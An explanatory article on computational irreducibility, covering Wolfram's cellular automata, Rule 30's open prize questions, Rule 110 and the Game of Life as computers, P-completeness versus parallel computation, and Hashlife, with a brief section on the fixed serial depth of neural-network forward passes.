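# Computational irreducibility: which questions about the future can be answered only by step-by-step simulation

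## What it means for a question to have no shortcut

A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its later states with substantially less computation than running the process itself. The physicist Stephen Wolfram formulated the idea in the early 1980s while studying very small programs that produce very complicated patterns. A forecaster may know the rules and starting point of such a process exactly and still have to go through the steps to predict its later states.

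If someone drops a ball from a tall tower and asks how far it has fallen after t seconds, the answer is about 4.9t² metres, ignoring air resistance. Calculating this takes the same few operations whether t is half a second or five seconds. The ball has to pass through every position on the way down, but the formula gives the distance at any time without calculating the earlier positions.

Suppose a program shuffles a deck of 52 cards in rounds. In each round, it reads the value of the top card (an ace counts as one, a king as thirteen), moves that many cards from the top of the deck to the bottom, and then interleaves the two halves of the deck perfectly, leaving the top card on top. Which card is on top after a million rounds? The rule is short and involves no chance, but no formula for the answer is apparent, and the obvious way to find out is to run the million rounds.

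A process may have a shortcut that is hard to notice by watching it run. If the program only interleaves the halves, without the step that depends on the top card, the deck returns to its original order every eight rounds. A million is a multiple of eight, so the deck is back in its original order after a million rounds.

### Wolfram's claim and the reason for it

Wolfram's examples were cellular automata, which are grids of cells, each in one of a few states, all updated together by a fixed local rule. In the simplest kind, the grid is a single line, every cell is black or white, and a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can show eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns black or white to each combination, so there are 256 possible rules. *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) describes a rule under which one black cell spreads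 until it fills the picture. After t steps the row has 2t + 1 black cells, so the number at any step can be calculated without running the automaton. Other rules of the same form produce patterns that look random.

Wolfram (1984), in *Cellular automata as models of complexity*, sorted cellular automaton rules into four classes by what happens to a disordered starting row. The row becomes uniform, settles into stable or repeating structures, stays chaotic, or produces complicated local structures, some of which travel. Wolfram argued that prediction requires a computation more efficient than the automaton's own evolution. Such shortcuts clearly exist for the uniform and repeating classes, but there might, in general, be none for the other two. Wolfram thought that explicit simulation would probably be needed for almost all starting rows in the class with travelling structures, but for only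 a small fraction of those in the chaotic class. A year later, Wolfram expected most chaotic automata to be irreducible as well.

The later *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (Wolfram, 1985) extended the claim to physics and gave the reason for it. Theorists can skip steps when their calculations are more sophisticated than any the physical system can perform. But a calculation has to run on a computer, which is also a physical system. If the system being studied can itself act as a computer, the predictor can't perform fundamentally more sophisticated calculations than the system can. Wolfram concluded that reducibility "may well be the exception rather than the rule".

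Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* (2002) broadens the claim with the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any other system's. A predictor has to reach the outcome before the system does, and if the principle holds, it usually cannot. The principle is an unproven conjecture, which Wolfram supports with many examples.

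The reasoning also has a gap, because two computers can be capable of the same computations while one uses a far better method for a particular job. A narrower conclusion does follow, that no general trick can greatly speed up a universal machine, meaning one that can run any program. Such a trick would have to speed up every program, including those already close to the fastest possible. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, turn this into a proof for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Some functions take about n² log² n steps and provably cannot be computed in n², so nobody can speed up every program on a universal machine by more than roughly a factor of log² n. The proof leaves open whether a particular program, such as the card shuffler, has a shortcut.

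### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut is any method that gives the requested answer with much less total work, or with many fewer serial steps, than running the process. Faster hardware shortens the wait without saving any computation, as MathWorld's *Computational Irreducibility* points out. Rewriting the rule to carry out several steps at a time also helps little, since Wolfram notes that the new rule is more complicated and may take as much computation as the steps it replaces. A constant-factor speedup doesn't count as a shortcut, because by a theorem that Zwirn and Delahaye cite, a suitably enlarged Turing machine can cut the running time by any fixed factor, apart from the time it takes to read the input.

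Real shortcuts tend to save far more than that. For some automata with repetitive or nested patterns, Wolfram shows a method that takes 20 steps to find the colour of a cell after a million steps, because 1,000,000 has 20 binary digits. Doubling the time ahead adds one step to the prediction. Wolfram observes that one can always build some formula for the outcome of a process, but the formula is a shortcut only if it is easy to evaluate.

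"No shortcut" has proved hard to define exactly. Under the natural definition, a process has no shortcut if the only way to reach step n is to pass through the n − 1 steps before it. Zwirn and Delahaye object that this is too strict, because a program could avoid the original states without saving any time, by following a slightly altered copy of each one and correcting the difference at the end. Under their revised definition, which allows for such copies, a function is irreducible if every machine that computes its nth value must first produce, in order, something close to each earlier value. "Close" means that a short extra calculation (on the order of one nth of the whole running time) recovers the exact value. No machine can compute the nth value of such a function faster than the fastest machine that lists all the values in turn. Whether any function meets this definition was still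 an open problem when Zwirn reviewed the subject in 2023.

### Total work and serial depth

"It can't be predicted" can mean that no computation gives the answer, that the computation is too large, or that it has too many steps that must be done one after another. More processors help only with the second problem.

Some questions have no general method of solution, however long the computer runs. The best known is Alan Turing's halting problem, the problem of determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Such questions concern unlimited time. A simulation can always determine whether a pattern in an automaton is still alive after a billion steps, but determining whether it will ever die out is harder. As Wolfram explains, there is no upper bound on how long one might have to watch an irreducible automaton to find out.

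The computation of any computable answer can be measured in two separate ways. *Total work* is the number of elementary operations it uses across all processors. *Serial depth* is the number of operations in the longest chain where each must wait for the previous one.

Adding a million numbers takes 999,999 additions. One processor does them one after another, but 500,000 processors can each add a pair, then half of them can add the results in pairs, and so on. About 20 rounds are enough, because doubling 20 times gives slightly more than a million. The total work is the same, but the serial depth falls from a million to 20. The card program's million rounds take a similar amount of work, within a constant factor, but each round needs the deck left by the previous one. Extra processors wouldn't help unless someone found a different way to get the answer.

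A program that sums a million numbers usually keeps a running total and adds the next number to it, so every update needs the previous result. The numbers can instead be added in separate groups, but only because addition gives the same answer however the terms are grouped. So a program that runs step by step is weak evidence that its question has to be answered step by step.

A question can also require a great deal of work but little depth. One example is whether a given row of ten cells could appear after 100 steps of a nearest-neighbour automaton, from any start. Only 210 starting cells can affect those ten, so Wolfram's method of trying every possible start means testing 2²¹⁰ rows, or about 10⁶³. The tests are independent and each is only 100 steps deep, so enough processors could give the answer almost at once, but no one will ever have that many.

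Computer scientists have a theory of which problems parallelize. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, start from the class P, which contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps for an input of length n grows as a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, rather than as 2ⁿ. The class NC (for "Nick's Class", after the computer scientist Nick Pippenger) is the part of P that can be solved in time polynomial in log n with polynomially many processors. When n is a million, log n is about 20, so a method that takes (log n)² rounds finishes in about 400. Addition is in NC, and so is sorting, though sorting seems to need a long series of comparisons and swaps. With a processor for every pair of items, a computer can compare all the pairs at once, then count how many others each item exceeds to find its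 place in the sorted list.

A problem is P-complete if it is among the hardest polynomial-time problems to parallelize. If any P-complete problem is in NC, then every polynomial-time problem is. A standard example is computing the output of a circuit of logic gates from its wiring and inputs. Any polynomial-time program can be converted into such a circuit, and the conversion is itself easy to parallelize, so a fast parallel method for evaluating circuits would yield one for every problem in P.

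Most researchers take P-completeness as a sign that a problem is inherently sequential, but it does not prove this. Greenlaw and colleagues knew of no problem that anyone had proved to be inherently sequential. Even if someone proved that P and NC differ, a parallel method might still solve a P-complete problem that takes n sequential steps in √n parallel rounds. For a million steps, that would be a thousand rounds.

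### Hard in general, easy in particular

P-completeness describes the worst case, the hardest inputs of a given size. Typical inputs may be much easier. In *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation*, Wolfram runs one small Turing machine on every input of 11 binary digits. The slowest run takes 43 steps, but the median is 13. Restricting the problem can also remove the difficulty. Linear programming, which finds the best value of a quantity under linear constraints, is P-complete, but Greenlaw and colleagues list the version with two variables per constraint among the problems with a fast parallel method.

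The idea of having no shortcut means little for a single fixed question. As Zwirn and Delahaye remark, the fastest program that produces a particular finite answer is always one that just prints it. For example, some one-line program prints the name of the top card after a million rounds. That program doesn't help someone who doesn't yet know which one it is, but its existence means that a claim of irreducibility has to concern either a whole family of questions (any starting deck, any number of rounds) or a predictor that has not already seen the answer.

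Lack of computation is also different from lack of data. Chaos is a problem of data, because small errors in the starting state grow until they make the forecast useless. Yet chaotic systems can have good formulas, as Wolfram also notes. One such system doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops the whole-number part, and repeats. After t rounds the result is the fractional part of 2ᵗ times the starting number, which is as direct as the formula for the ball. But an error of one part in a billion at the start spreads over the entire range after 30 rounds. In the card program, by contrast, the data are complete and exact, and the only difficulty is the computing.

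Whether there is a shortcut depends largely on the question. An exact question is about the full state, while a coarse question is about a summary, class or probability of the outcome. "What are the chances that the top card is red?" can be answered without simulating any rounds: about one half, if the deck mixes well. "Is the top card red?" is also coarse, but it may be just as hard as finding the order of the whole deck, since there is no obvious way to follow the colour without following the cards. Coarse questions get easier when the details average out. Wolfram allowed for this at the end of his 1985 paper, where he remarked that some questions about irreducible systems may still have simpler answers.

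### Why this matters for a predictive AI

A predictive AI, or oracle AI, is a system meant to answer questions about what will happen, not to act. Today such a system would most likely be a neural network, which passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer does a huge number of multiplications in parallel, and the next layer can't start until it has the results. One run through the stack is called a forward pass. The number of layers is the same for easy and hard questions, so a single forward pass can do a lot of total work but has a small, fixed serial depth.

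This design suits adding up many numbers fairly well, but not performing a million dependent updates, unless the question has a shortcut and training has found it. Otherwise, the system can write out intermediate reasoning and read it back, so that each new piece of text adds another pass and therefore more serial steps. It can also hand the problem to a simulator, which for the card program means writing a dozen lines of code and running them for a few seconds. Or it can approximate, and report that each card has roughly one chance in 52 of being on top.

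## Rule 30: the standard example of an unpredictable program

Rule 30 is one of the 256 nearest-neighbour rules for a row of black and white cells. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the rule is

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right).

"Centre OR right" is 1 if at least one of those two cells is 1, and XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ. So if a cell and its right neighbour are both white, the new cell has the left neighbour's colour. Otherwise it has the opposite colour. From a single black cell, the first five rows are:

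```
step 0          1
step 1        1 1 1
step 2      1 1 0 0 1
step 3    1 1 0 1 1 1 1
step 4  1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The centre cell at step 2 is white because all three cells above it are black, and 1 XOR (1 OR 1) is 0. At step 3 the cells above are 1, 0 and 0, so the centre is black again, because 1 XOR (0 OR 0) is 1. The centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and stays irregular for as long as anyone has run it. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reports trying many kinds of statistical tests on the column and finding no significant departure from randomness.

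The obvious way to find the nth centre cell is to run the rule for n steps. This requires computing only the cells that the pattern has reached and that can still affect the answer, which form a diamond of about n²/2 cells. Wolfram's desktop computer produced the first 100,000 centre cells in under 0.4 seconds. Because the work grows as the square of n, the same computer would take about 40 seconds to produce a million and more than a year to produce a billion.

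### Why Rule 90 is easy

Rule 90 leaves out the centre cell, so the new cell is left XOR right. Starting from one black cell, it produces Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers in black and the even numbers in white, because each number in the triangle is the sum of the two above it and XOR is addition modulo 2. The cell x places to the right of centre at step t is therefore the binomial coefficient C(t, (t + x)/2) modulo 2, or white if t + x is odd.

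We can tell whether C(t, k) is odd without calculating it. By a nineteenth-century theorem of Édouard Lucas, it is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k sits in a place where t also has a 1. For t = 10 and x = 6, k is 8. In binary, 10 is 1010 and 8 is 1000, so the coefficient is odd and the cell is black. For x = 2, k is 6, or 0110, which has a 1 in the fours place where 10 has a 0, so the cell is white. At step one trillion, the same comparison involves 40 binary digits.

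This works because XOR keeps the effects of different cells separate. If the starting row has several black cells, one can work out the pattern each would make alone and combine the patterns with XOR. Rule 150 (left XOR centre XOR right) has the same property. Rule 30 adds one term to Rule 150. In arithmetic modulo 2, its new cell is left + centre + right + centre × right. Because of the product, the effect of one cell depends on the colour of the next, so the patterns made by single cells can no longer be combined with XOR. Wolfram notes that the formula for several steps of Rule 30 gets longer as steps are added, with no sign of a simplification that would save work.

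A product term doesn't rule out a formula, though. Under Rule 22, a cell turns black if exactly one of the three cells above it is black, and writing this as arithmetic also takes a product. In *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30*, Chan-López and Martín-Ruiz (2026) prove an exact formula for every row that Rule 22 produces from one black cell. On even-numbered rows the black cells are always at least four places apart, so the product has no effect on the next row, and the pattern stays regular. The number of black cells in row 7, for example, can be found by halving 7 and rounding down to get 3. In binary, 3 has two 1s, so the count starts at 1 and doubles twice to 4, then triples to 12 because 7 is odd. No one has found a comparable formula for Rule 30.

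Some cells of Rule 30 can be predicted without running every step. The colours along any diagonal parallel to the pattern's right edge repeat with a fixed period. The diagonal seven places in from the edge repeats every 32 steps. A million is a multiple of 32, so the cell on that diagonal at step 1,000,000 has the same colour as the one at step 0. That cell is seven places to the left of the starting cell and is white. But Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, proves that the mth diagonal has a period longer than m/2, so the periods grow without limit. The centre column crosses onto a deeper diagonal at every step, so the formula for any one diagonal gives only one cell of the column.

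### The three prize questions

In 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for the answers to three questions about the centre column that grows from a single black cell:

1. Does the column always remain non-periodic, or does it eventually settle into a repeating cycle?
2. Do black and white occur equally often in the long run?
3. Does finding the nth cell take at least on the order of n operations?

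All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to the *Rule 30* page of Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, an independent project working on the first.

Rule 30's centre column shows no cycle in its first billion steps, but a cycle can start late. In a four-colour automaton described by Wolfram, the centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then keeps one colour for at least a million more. The mathematician Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns of Rule 30 can both become periodic. Her proof runs the rule sideways, from right to left. The left neighbour enters the rule through XOR, so one can recover its colour from the other two cells and the result. Two adjacent columns therefore determine every column to their left.

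Two adjacent columns cannot both repeat from some step onward. If they did, every column to their left would also repeat from that step, with a common period. A column far enough to the left would still be white throughout the first such period, so it would stay white forever. But the left edge of the pattern is always black, and it eventually reaches that column. Nobody has extended this argument to a single column.

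On the second question, the first billion cells contain 500,025,038 black ones and 499,974,962 white ones. One can reasonably estimate, without running the program, that about half of the first trillion cells are black. But nobody has proved that the share approaches one half, just as nobody has proved that each digit appears equally often in π.

The third question is about irreducibility. Its threshold of n operations, which Wolfram calls "somewhat arbitrary", is low, since running the rule takes on the order of n². Wolfram knows of no method that takes on the order of n^γ operations for any γ below 2. When n is a million, n² is a trillion, so the answer to the third question could still be yes even if a method saved almost all of the work. Proven lower bounds are even further from what happens in practice. Wolfram points out that almost all the explicit ones, for any computation, come down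 to the time needed to read the input, which here is only the digits of n.

If the column became periodic, the answer to the third question would be no, because anyone could find the nth cell by dividing n by the period and looking up the remainder. A long-run excess of one colour would help far less, because it would let someone compress the column only by a constant factor, which is too small a saving to count as a shortcut.

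Theorists usually show that a system is hard to predict by building a computer inside it. They have done this for Rule 110, and predicting its outcome from an arbitrary starting row is P-complete. Rule 30's pattern has no obvious parts for building a computer. Even if someone built one, the proof would show only that some starting rows are hard. The prize question fixes the starting row at one black cell and varies only n, so there is nowhere to encode a program.

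### Two partial results from 2026

Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proves that the centre column never becomes constant if the starting row has a finite, nonzero number of black cells. Suppose the centre stays white. The next centre cell is left XOR (0 OR right), so the left neighbour must have the same colour as the right one. Applying this condition to later steps determines the whole left half of the row, cell by cell, from the right half. Unless the row is entirely white, the left half has black cells in every second place without end, so the number of black cells can't be finite. The argument for a centre that stays black is similar, and that case already followed from Jen's work. Condrey also proves that if all the black cells lie within w places of the centre, the column can begin with at most w + 2 cells of one colour.

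The proof needs a property specific to Rule 30, because Rule 90 can also be run sideways, yet under Rule 90 a white cell between two black ones stays white forever if the rest of the row is white. Preserving differences isn't enough either, because both rules do it. If two starting rows differ in finitely many cells, the rightmost difference moves one place to the right at each step and never disappears. *Computing functions through the orbits of dynamical systems* (2026) uses this to show that Rule 30 keeps all 2ᵏ possible settings of k inputs distinct forever. Condrey gets the stronger result for Rule 30 from the OR in its formula. The next case, a column that ends up alternating between black and white, is still open, as is every longer cycle.

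The second result concerns finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. A finite automaton reads the digits of n one at a time, updates its state after each digit, and outputs a colour at the end. If one could generate the centre column from binary digits, it would find the millionth cell in about 20 steps. A two-state automaton, for example, can generate the Thue–Morse sequence, whose nth term is 1 when n has an odd number of 1s in binary.

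Nersissian shows that a machine would need at least 8,191 states to work out the colour of cell n in Rule 30's centre column by reading the binary digits of n, lowest first. If two endings of n left the machine in the same state, adding the same higher digits to both would always give the same colour. Nersissian took all 8,191 endings of up to 12 digits, completed each in the same 31 ways, and compared the resulting colours, using the first 131,072 cells of the column. No two endings gave the same 31 colours, so each needs its own state.

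Neither result sets a minimum on the computation needed to find one cell. Condrey's theorem still allows a column that alternates forever, which would be easy to predict. Even a proof that the column never repeats would not set a minimum, because the Thue–Morse sequence never repeats either, and any term of it can be found by counting the 1s in the binary form of its position. Nersissian's bound excludes automata with fewer than 8,191 states, but an automaton with a million states might still generate the column, and it could find any cell in one step per digit of the cell's position. Excluding finite automata of every size would not be enough either, because some problems that no finite automaton can solve are easy for an ordinary program, such as determining from a number's binary digits whether it is a perfect square.

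### Speeding up Rule 30 by merging steps

A lookup table is the one proven way to beat the direct method. A cell's colour k steps from now depends on 2k + 1 cells in the present row. A program can work out the result for every combination of those cells once, store the results in a table, and then move forward k steps at a time with one lookup per cell. For k = 3, the table has 128 entries. Wolfram doubted that storing the results of many steps would speed up Rule 30 significantly, because all blocks of cells seem to occur about equally often in its rows.

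Running the merged rule takes about n²/k operations, and building the table takes about k² × 2²ᵏ. Increasing k reduces the first count but greatly increases the second. Natal and Al-saadi (2025), in *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition*, find the k at which the two are equal. This k grows roughly as log n. The total work then falls from about n² to n²/log n, and the table needs about n²/(log n)³ memory. For a million steps, k is about 14 and the table has roughly half a billion entries, so the program computes only one row in every 14.

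On real computers the method is slower than ordinary code, which packs many cells into one machine word and updates them together. Natal and Al-saadi estimate that with a 27-step table, which would fill 4.5 petabytes, the method would have to run for about 60 years before it overtook the ordinary program. Their count of operations also assumes that looking up an entry takes one step, however large the table is.

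Still, the method shows that Rule 30 is reducible if irreducibility means that nothing reaches step n with fewer operations than running every step. The same is true of every other one-dimensional automaton that takes n² operations to run, because the merging works for all of them. But the saving is tiny compared with the shortcut for Rule 90. Doubling n adds only one to the logarithm, and the remaining rows still have to be computed in order, so the serial depth falls by the same small factor. A claim that Rule 30 is irreducible therefore has to allow for savings of this size. One such claim is that no method takes fewer than n^1.9 operations.

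### What a proof of irreducibility would require

Irreducibility means both that no method is much faster than step-by-step simulation and that every method must go through the intermediate steps. One claim can be true without the other. Until the 1990s, mathematicians assumed that finding the nth digit of π required all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to compute a binary digit of π without them, but it doesn't save much work, because, as Wolfram notes, it still takes at least on the order of n operations.

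For an automaton to be irreducible in Zwirn and Delahaye's sense, every machine that finds its nth row must on the way produce data from which a short extra program can recover each earlier row. They prove that no machine can then beat the fastest step-by-step simulation by more than a constant factor. They take any machine that finds the nth row and modify it to pause whenever the data for an earlier row appear, run the extra program, write out the exact row, and continue. There are n pauses, each short compared with one nth of the simulation's running time, so together they add almost nothing. The modified machine writes out every row in order, so it is a simulation and can't be faster than the fastest one. The original machine took almost the same time, so it can't be faster by more than a constant factor.

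Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, later loosened the definition. Recovering an earlier value may now take as long as an average step, and the condition need hold only for infinitely many n, not all. Zwirn wanted the definition to cover cases such as an irreducible sequence with a 1 inserted after every term, where half the terms are trivial to predict and the rest are as hard as before. A sequence that meets the condition for every n is "strongly" irreducible.

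The theorem can also be used to show that something is not irreducible. Writing out n rows of Rule 30 takes on the order of n² operations, because the rows contain that many cells. The definition is so strict that Rule 30 would fail it if any Turing machine could find the nth row in n²/log n operations, a saving of only about a factor of log n. Natal and Al-saadi's method does not show this, because it assumes immediate access to every entry in a large table, while a Turing machine has to move along its tape to reach one. Rule 30 therefore remains a candidate for irreducibility.

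Zwirn and Delahaye list several candidates, including Rule 30, Rule 110 and the decimal digits of 2ⁿ. The digits of 2ⁿ fail the same test. Repeated squaring reaches 2ⁿ in about log n multiplications, and with a fast multiplication method the total work grows only slightly faster than n, while writing out all the earlier powers takes on the order of n² operations.

Nobody has proved that any natural system satisfies the definition. A proof for Rule 30 would have to show that every possible program for its rows computes something close to each earlier row along the way. That includes programs based on mathematics that no one has yet connected with cellular automata.

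## Rule 110 and the Game of Life: patterns that can act as computers

Some automata, unlike Rule 30, have obvious parts for building a computer. Small patterns travel across their grids, and mathematicians have used them as signals and combined them into circuits. Asking about one cell can then amount to asking what a computer will output.

The best-known example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway announced in 1970. It runs on a square grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A five-cell pattern called a glider reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. A larger pattern, called a gun, sends out gliders at regular intervals.

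### Circuits made of gliders

A glider that arrives at an agreed place and time stands for 1, and a missing glider stands for 0. Two gliders that meet at right angles destroy each other if their timing is correct. A NOT gate uses this collision, with a glider gun aimed across the input's path. If an input glider is present, it destroys the gun's glider and the output is 0. If there is no input glider, the gun's glider gets through and the output is 1.

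An AND gate needs one more crossing, where the output of the NOT gate crosses the path of a second input. The second input's glider survives only if nothing hits it, which requires the first input to be 1. So a glider continues along that path exactly when both inputs are 1. NOT and AND gates are enough to build any logic circuit.

One could therefore find the output of a circuit by laying it out as guns and gliders and checking whether a certain cell on the output path is alive at a certain step. The layout is easy to compute, and its size and running time grow only polynomially with the size of the circuit. A fast parallel method for predicting cells in Life would then also evaluate circuits, which is a P-complete problem. Direct simulation of Life takes polynomial time, so predicting Life is no harder than evaluating circuits and is also P-complete. According to *Lattice Gas Prediction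 is P-complete* (1997), finding one cell t steps ahead in a d-dimensional automaton takes on the order of tᵈ⁺¹ operations on one processor, or t rounds on many. Life has two dimensions, so the number of operations grows as t³.

The same argument works in other automata without gliders. Life Without Death is a variant of Life in which live cells never die, so nothing can move, but some patterns grow outward in long "ladders". In *Life Without Death is P-complete*, Griffeath and Moore build circuits from ladders that turn or block one another. *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* (1997) constructs circuits for two rules based on a vote among neighbouring cells.

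### The computer inside Rule 110

Rule 110 is a nearest-neighbour rule on a single row, like Rule 30. A white cell turns black if its right neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. All other cells keep their colour. The rule produces a repeating background, called the ether, through which several kinds of glider move at different speeds.

On a single row, signals can't go around each other, so wiring up a circuit is difficult. Matthew Cook instead used the gliders to run a simpler machine, the cyclic tag system. It has a tape of Ys and Ns and a fixed list of words, which it goes through one word per step, returning to the first word after the last. At each step it deletes the first symbol on the tape and, if that symbol was a Y, adds the current word to the end of the tape. If the list is NY, Y and the tape starts as YY, the tape becomes YNY, then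 NYY, then YY.

*A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) restates the construction as an explicit procedure. The tape is a series of glider clusters in the middle of the row. The list of words arrives from the right as an endless stream of gliders. The front of each word collides with the first tape symbol and destroys it. If the symbol was a Y, the word's gliders become moving data that pass through the rest of the tape. If it was an N, the collisions erase the word. Other gliders, called ossifiers, come in from the left and turn the moving data into new tape symbols.

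To run an ordinary program, Cook converts a Turing machine into a tag system (a similar machine with a different rule for each symbol), then into a cyclic tag system, and finally into a row of cells. The sequence 01101001101000 eventually appears in the row if and only if the Turing machine halts. Rule 110 is therefore universal, and no program can determine, for every starting row, whether that sequence will ever appear.

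### Why universality was not enough

A universal system is not necessarily fast. In Cook's original chain of conversions, simulating each step of the Turing machine could take exponentially many steps of Rule 110. The slowdown came from the tag system, which reads its tape using rules that don't depend on which symbols are next to each other. Cook explains that it could therefore use only a unary encoding, in which the number 1,000 takes 1,000 symbols instead of ten binary digits.

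With an encoding this slow, Rule 110 could be universal and still have a large shortcut. Suppose a Turing machine's first 100 steps took 2¹⁰⁰ steps of Rule 110, and someone found a way to predict any cell t steps ahead in (log₂ t)² operations. Predicting the outcome of those 100 steps would take 10,000 operations, more than running the Turing machine itself. The method would avoid simulating almost all of Rule 110's steps without speeding up any other computation, so a proof of universality could not rule it out. In a 2002 review of *A New Kind of Science*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson made the related point that a proof that a certain question about Rule 110's starting rows is hard would require Rule 110 to simulate Turing machines efficiently.

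Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, showed how Rule 110 can simulate a Turing machine efficiently. Their cyclic tag system keeps track of which symbols are adjacent, so it no longer needs a unary encoding. The figures in *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) imply that Rule 110 can simulate t steps of a Turing machine in about t² log t steps, up to a constant factor. For t = 100, t² log t is about 70,000, while 2ᵗ is about 10³⁰.

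Predicting t steps of Rule 110 from a given starting row is therefore P-complete. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011) recounts that researchers had already proved the same for nearest-neighbour automata with six colours and then with four. The Rule 110 result lowered the number of colours to two.

### What P-completeness rules out

If P differs from NC, no method using polynomially many processors can predict Rule 110 for every starting row in a number of parallel rounds polynomial in log t. P-completeness would still allow a method that takes √t rounds, so it does not establish the claim in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) that Rule 110 requires simulating each step "without shortcuts". *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* gives a stronger result, under a stronger assumption, for lattice gases, which model fluids as particles moving on a grid.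 Predicting them takes at least about √t rounds unless every polynomial-time problem has a parallel method that is faster by a polynomial factor.

The starting rows in the Rule 110 proof have a shortcut. Someone who recognizes that a row encodes a Turing machine can run that machine directly, in t steps instead of t² log t. The gap can be much larger in other automata. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) shows that, for any k, some automaton takes nᵏ steps to simulate n steps of a Turing machine and is still P-complete to predict. If k is 3, a million steps of the automaton simulate only 100 steps of the machine.

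P-completeness also does not establish whether random starting rows are hard to predict. The colour of a cell t steps ahead can depend on 2t + 1 starting cells, and the construction chooses all of them. A random row matches a particular choice with probability 1 in 2²ᵗ⁺¹, so the rows used in the proof almost never occur by chance. A method could fail on all of them and still be right about nearly every random row. Proving that random rows are hard to predict would require a theorem about average cases.

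### Whether P differs from NC

The conclusion about Rule 110 also depends on P ≠ NC, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. One reason to believe it is that people have looked for fast parallel methods for many P-complete problems and found none. For any single problem, though, a failed search is weak evidence, as a June 2026 result shows.

In the bipartite matching problem, there are n workers and n jobs, and each worker can do only some of the jobs. The task is to determine whether every worker can have a different job and, if so, to find an assignment. Textbook methods do this in polynomial time, whereas trying every assignment would mean checking n! possibilities. Whether the problem was in NC had been an open question since the 1980s. In June 2026 Chatterjee, Ghosh, Gurjar, Raj and Thierauf proved that it is (Aaronson 2026, *Bipartite matching is in NC!*). Their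 method determines whether an assignment exists and finds one if it does, according to *On the CGGRT Criterion for Detecting Bipartite Perfect Matchings in NC* (2026).

In 1979 László Lovász found a fast parallel test that uses random numbers, which strongly suggested that such a method existed. The test uses a table with a row for each worker and a column for each job. Each entry is a random number if the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise. The table's determinant, which computers can calculate quickly in parallel, is almost certainly nonzero if a full assignment exists and always zero if none does. By the late 1980s random methods could also find the assignment, so the remaining problem was to do without the randomness.

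No comparable hint exists for P-complete problems. A fast parallel method for any one of them would also give one for all the others, so the failure to find one for circuits, Rule 110, Life and many other problems is evidence, though not proof, that none exists. It is stronger evidence than four decades without a fast deterministic parallel method for matching.

In autumn 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic proved several results that complexity theorists had wanted for decades. Aaronson's blog post of 25 November, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), lists some of them, including VP ≠ VNP (a version of P ≠ NP for computing polynomials) and the exact exponent of matrix multiplication. The list does not include P ≠ NC, which appears to still be open. Aaronson expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long, but that would not settle whether P ≠ NC, because it would separate P from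 a larger class of problems, while NC is contained in P.

A related question concerns circuits with a fixed number of layers, which resemble a single forward pass through a neural network. The class TC0 contains the problems these circuits can solve with polynomially many gates, each of which can compare a count of its inputs with a threshold. In the class NC1, gates have only two inputs, but the number of layers can grow as log n, where n is the length of the input. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1. Whether NC1 contains anything more was still an open question in August 2026, according to the open-problem page *TC0 wires*, and Aaronson's November list has no proof that it does.

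The known lower bounds for such circuits are small. A threshold circuit with d layers needs about n^(1 + 2.41⁻ᵈ) wires to determine whether the number of 1s in its n input bits is odd or even. For a million inputs and five layers, that is about 1.2 million wires, ignoring a constant factor. One way to exclude TC0 would be to prove that the number of wires needed for some problem in NC1 grows faster than any polynomial. *TC0 wires* explains that a weaker bound would also be enough, namely that one of the hardest problems in NC1 needs about n^(1 + c⁻ᵈ) wires for every number c above 1.

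### Hashlife: skipping ahead when patterns repeat

Although predicting Life is P-complete, a computer can run some Life patterns for a trillion steps in under a second using a method now called Hashlife, which the programmer Bill Gosper invented. *Exploiting Regularities in Large Cellular Spaces* (Gosper, 1984) describes how the method stores the future of every block of cells it has worked out and reuses the result whenever an identical block appears, anywhere on the grid and at any time.

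In Life, nothing can travel faster than one cell per step, so a 4 × 4 block determines its middle four cells one step later. Likewise, an 8 × 8 block determines its central 4 × 4 square two steps later, and a 256 × 256 block determines its central 128 × 128 square 64 steps later. Each time the width of the block doubles, so does the number of steps.

Hashlife stores a large block of cells as references to its four quarters, and adds a reference to the block's future centre once it has computed that centre. It keeps only one copy of any block, so an empty grid 2³² cells wide needs 33 stored blocks, one for each size. To compute the future centre of a new block, Hashlife first finds the future centres of nine overlapping blocks half as wide, which covers half the jump forward in time. It then combines these results into four blocks and finds their future centres to complete the jump. A jump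 of any length therefore needs 13 smaller results, and the program may already have stored many of them.

This merges steps much as the lookup table for Rule 30 does, but Hashlife computes an entry only when its block occurs. How much work this saves depends on how often blocks recur. In a 2006 article in Dr. Dobb's, the programmer Tomas Rokicki reported running the breeder, a pattern that lays down rows of glider guns as it moves. Hashlife took less than a second to reach step one trillion and count about 1.3 × 10²¹ live cells. Gosper ran a pattern that travels and leaves a trail of debris. Once the debris had settled into a regular form, the simulation's speed doubled every two or three minutes.

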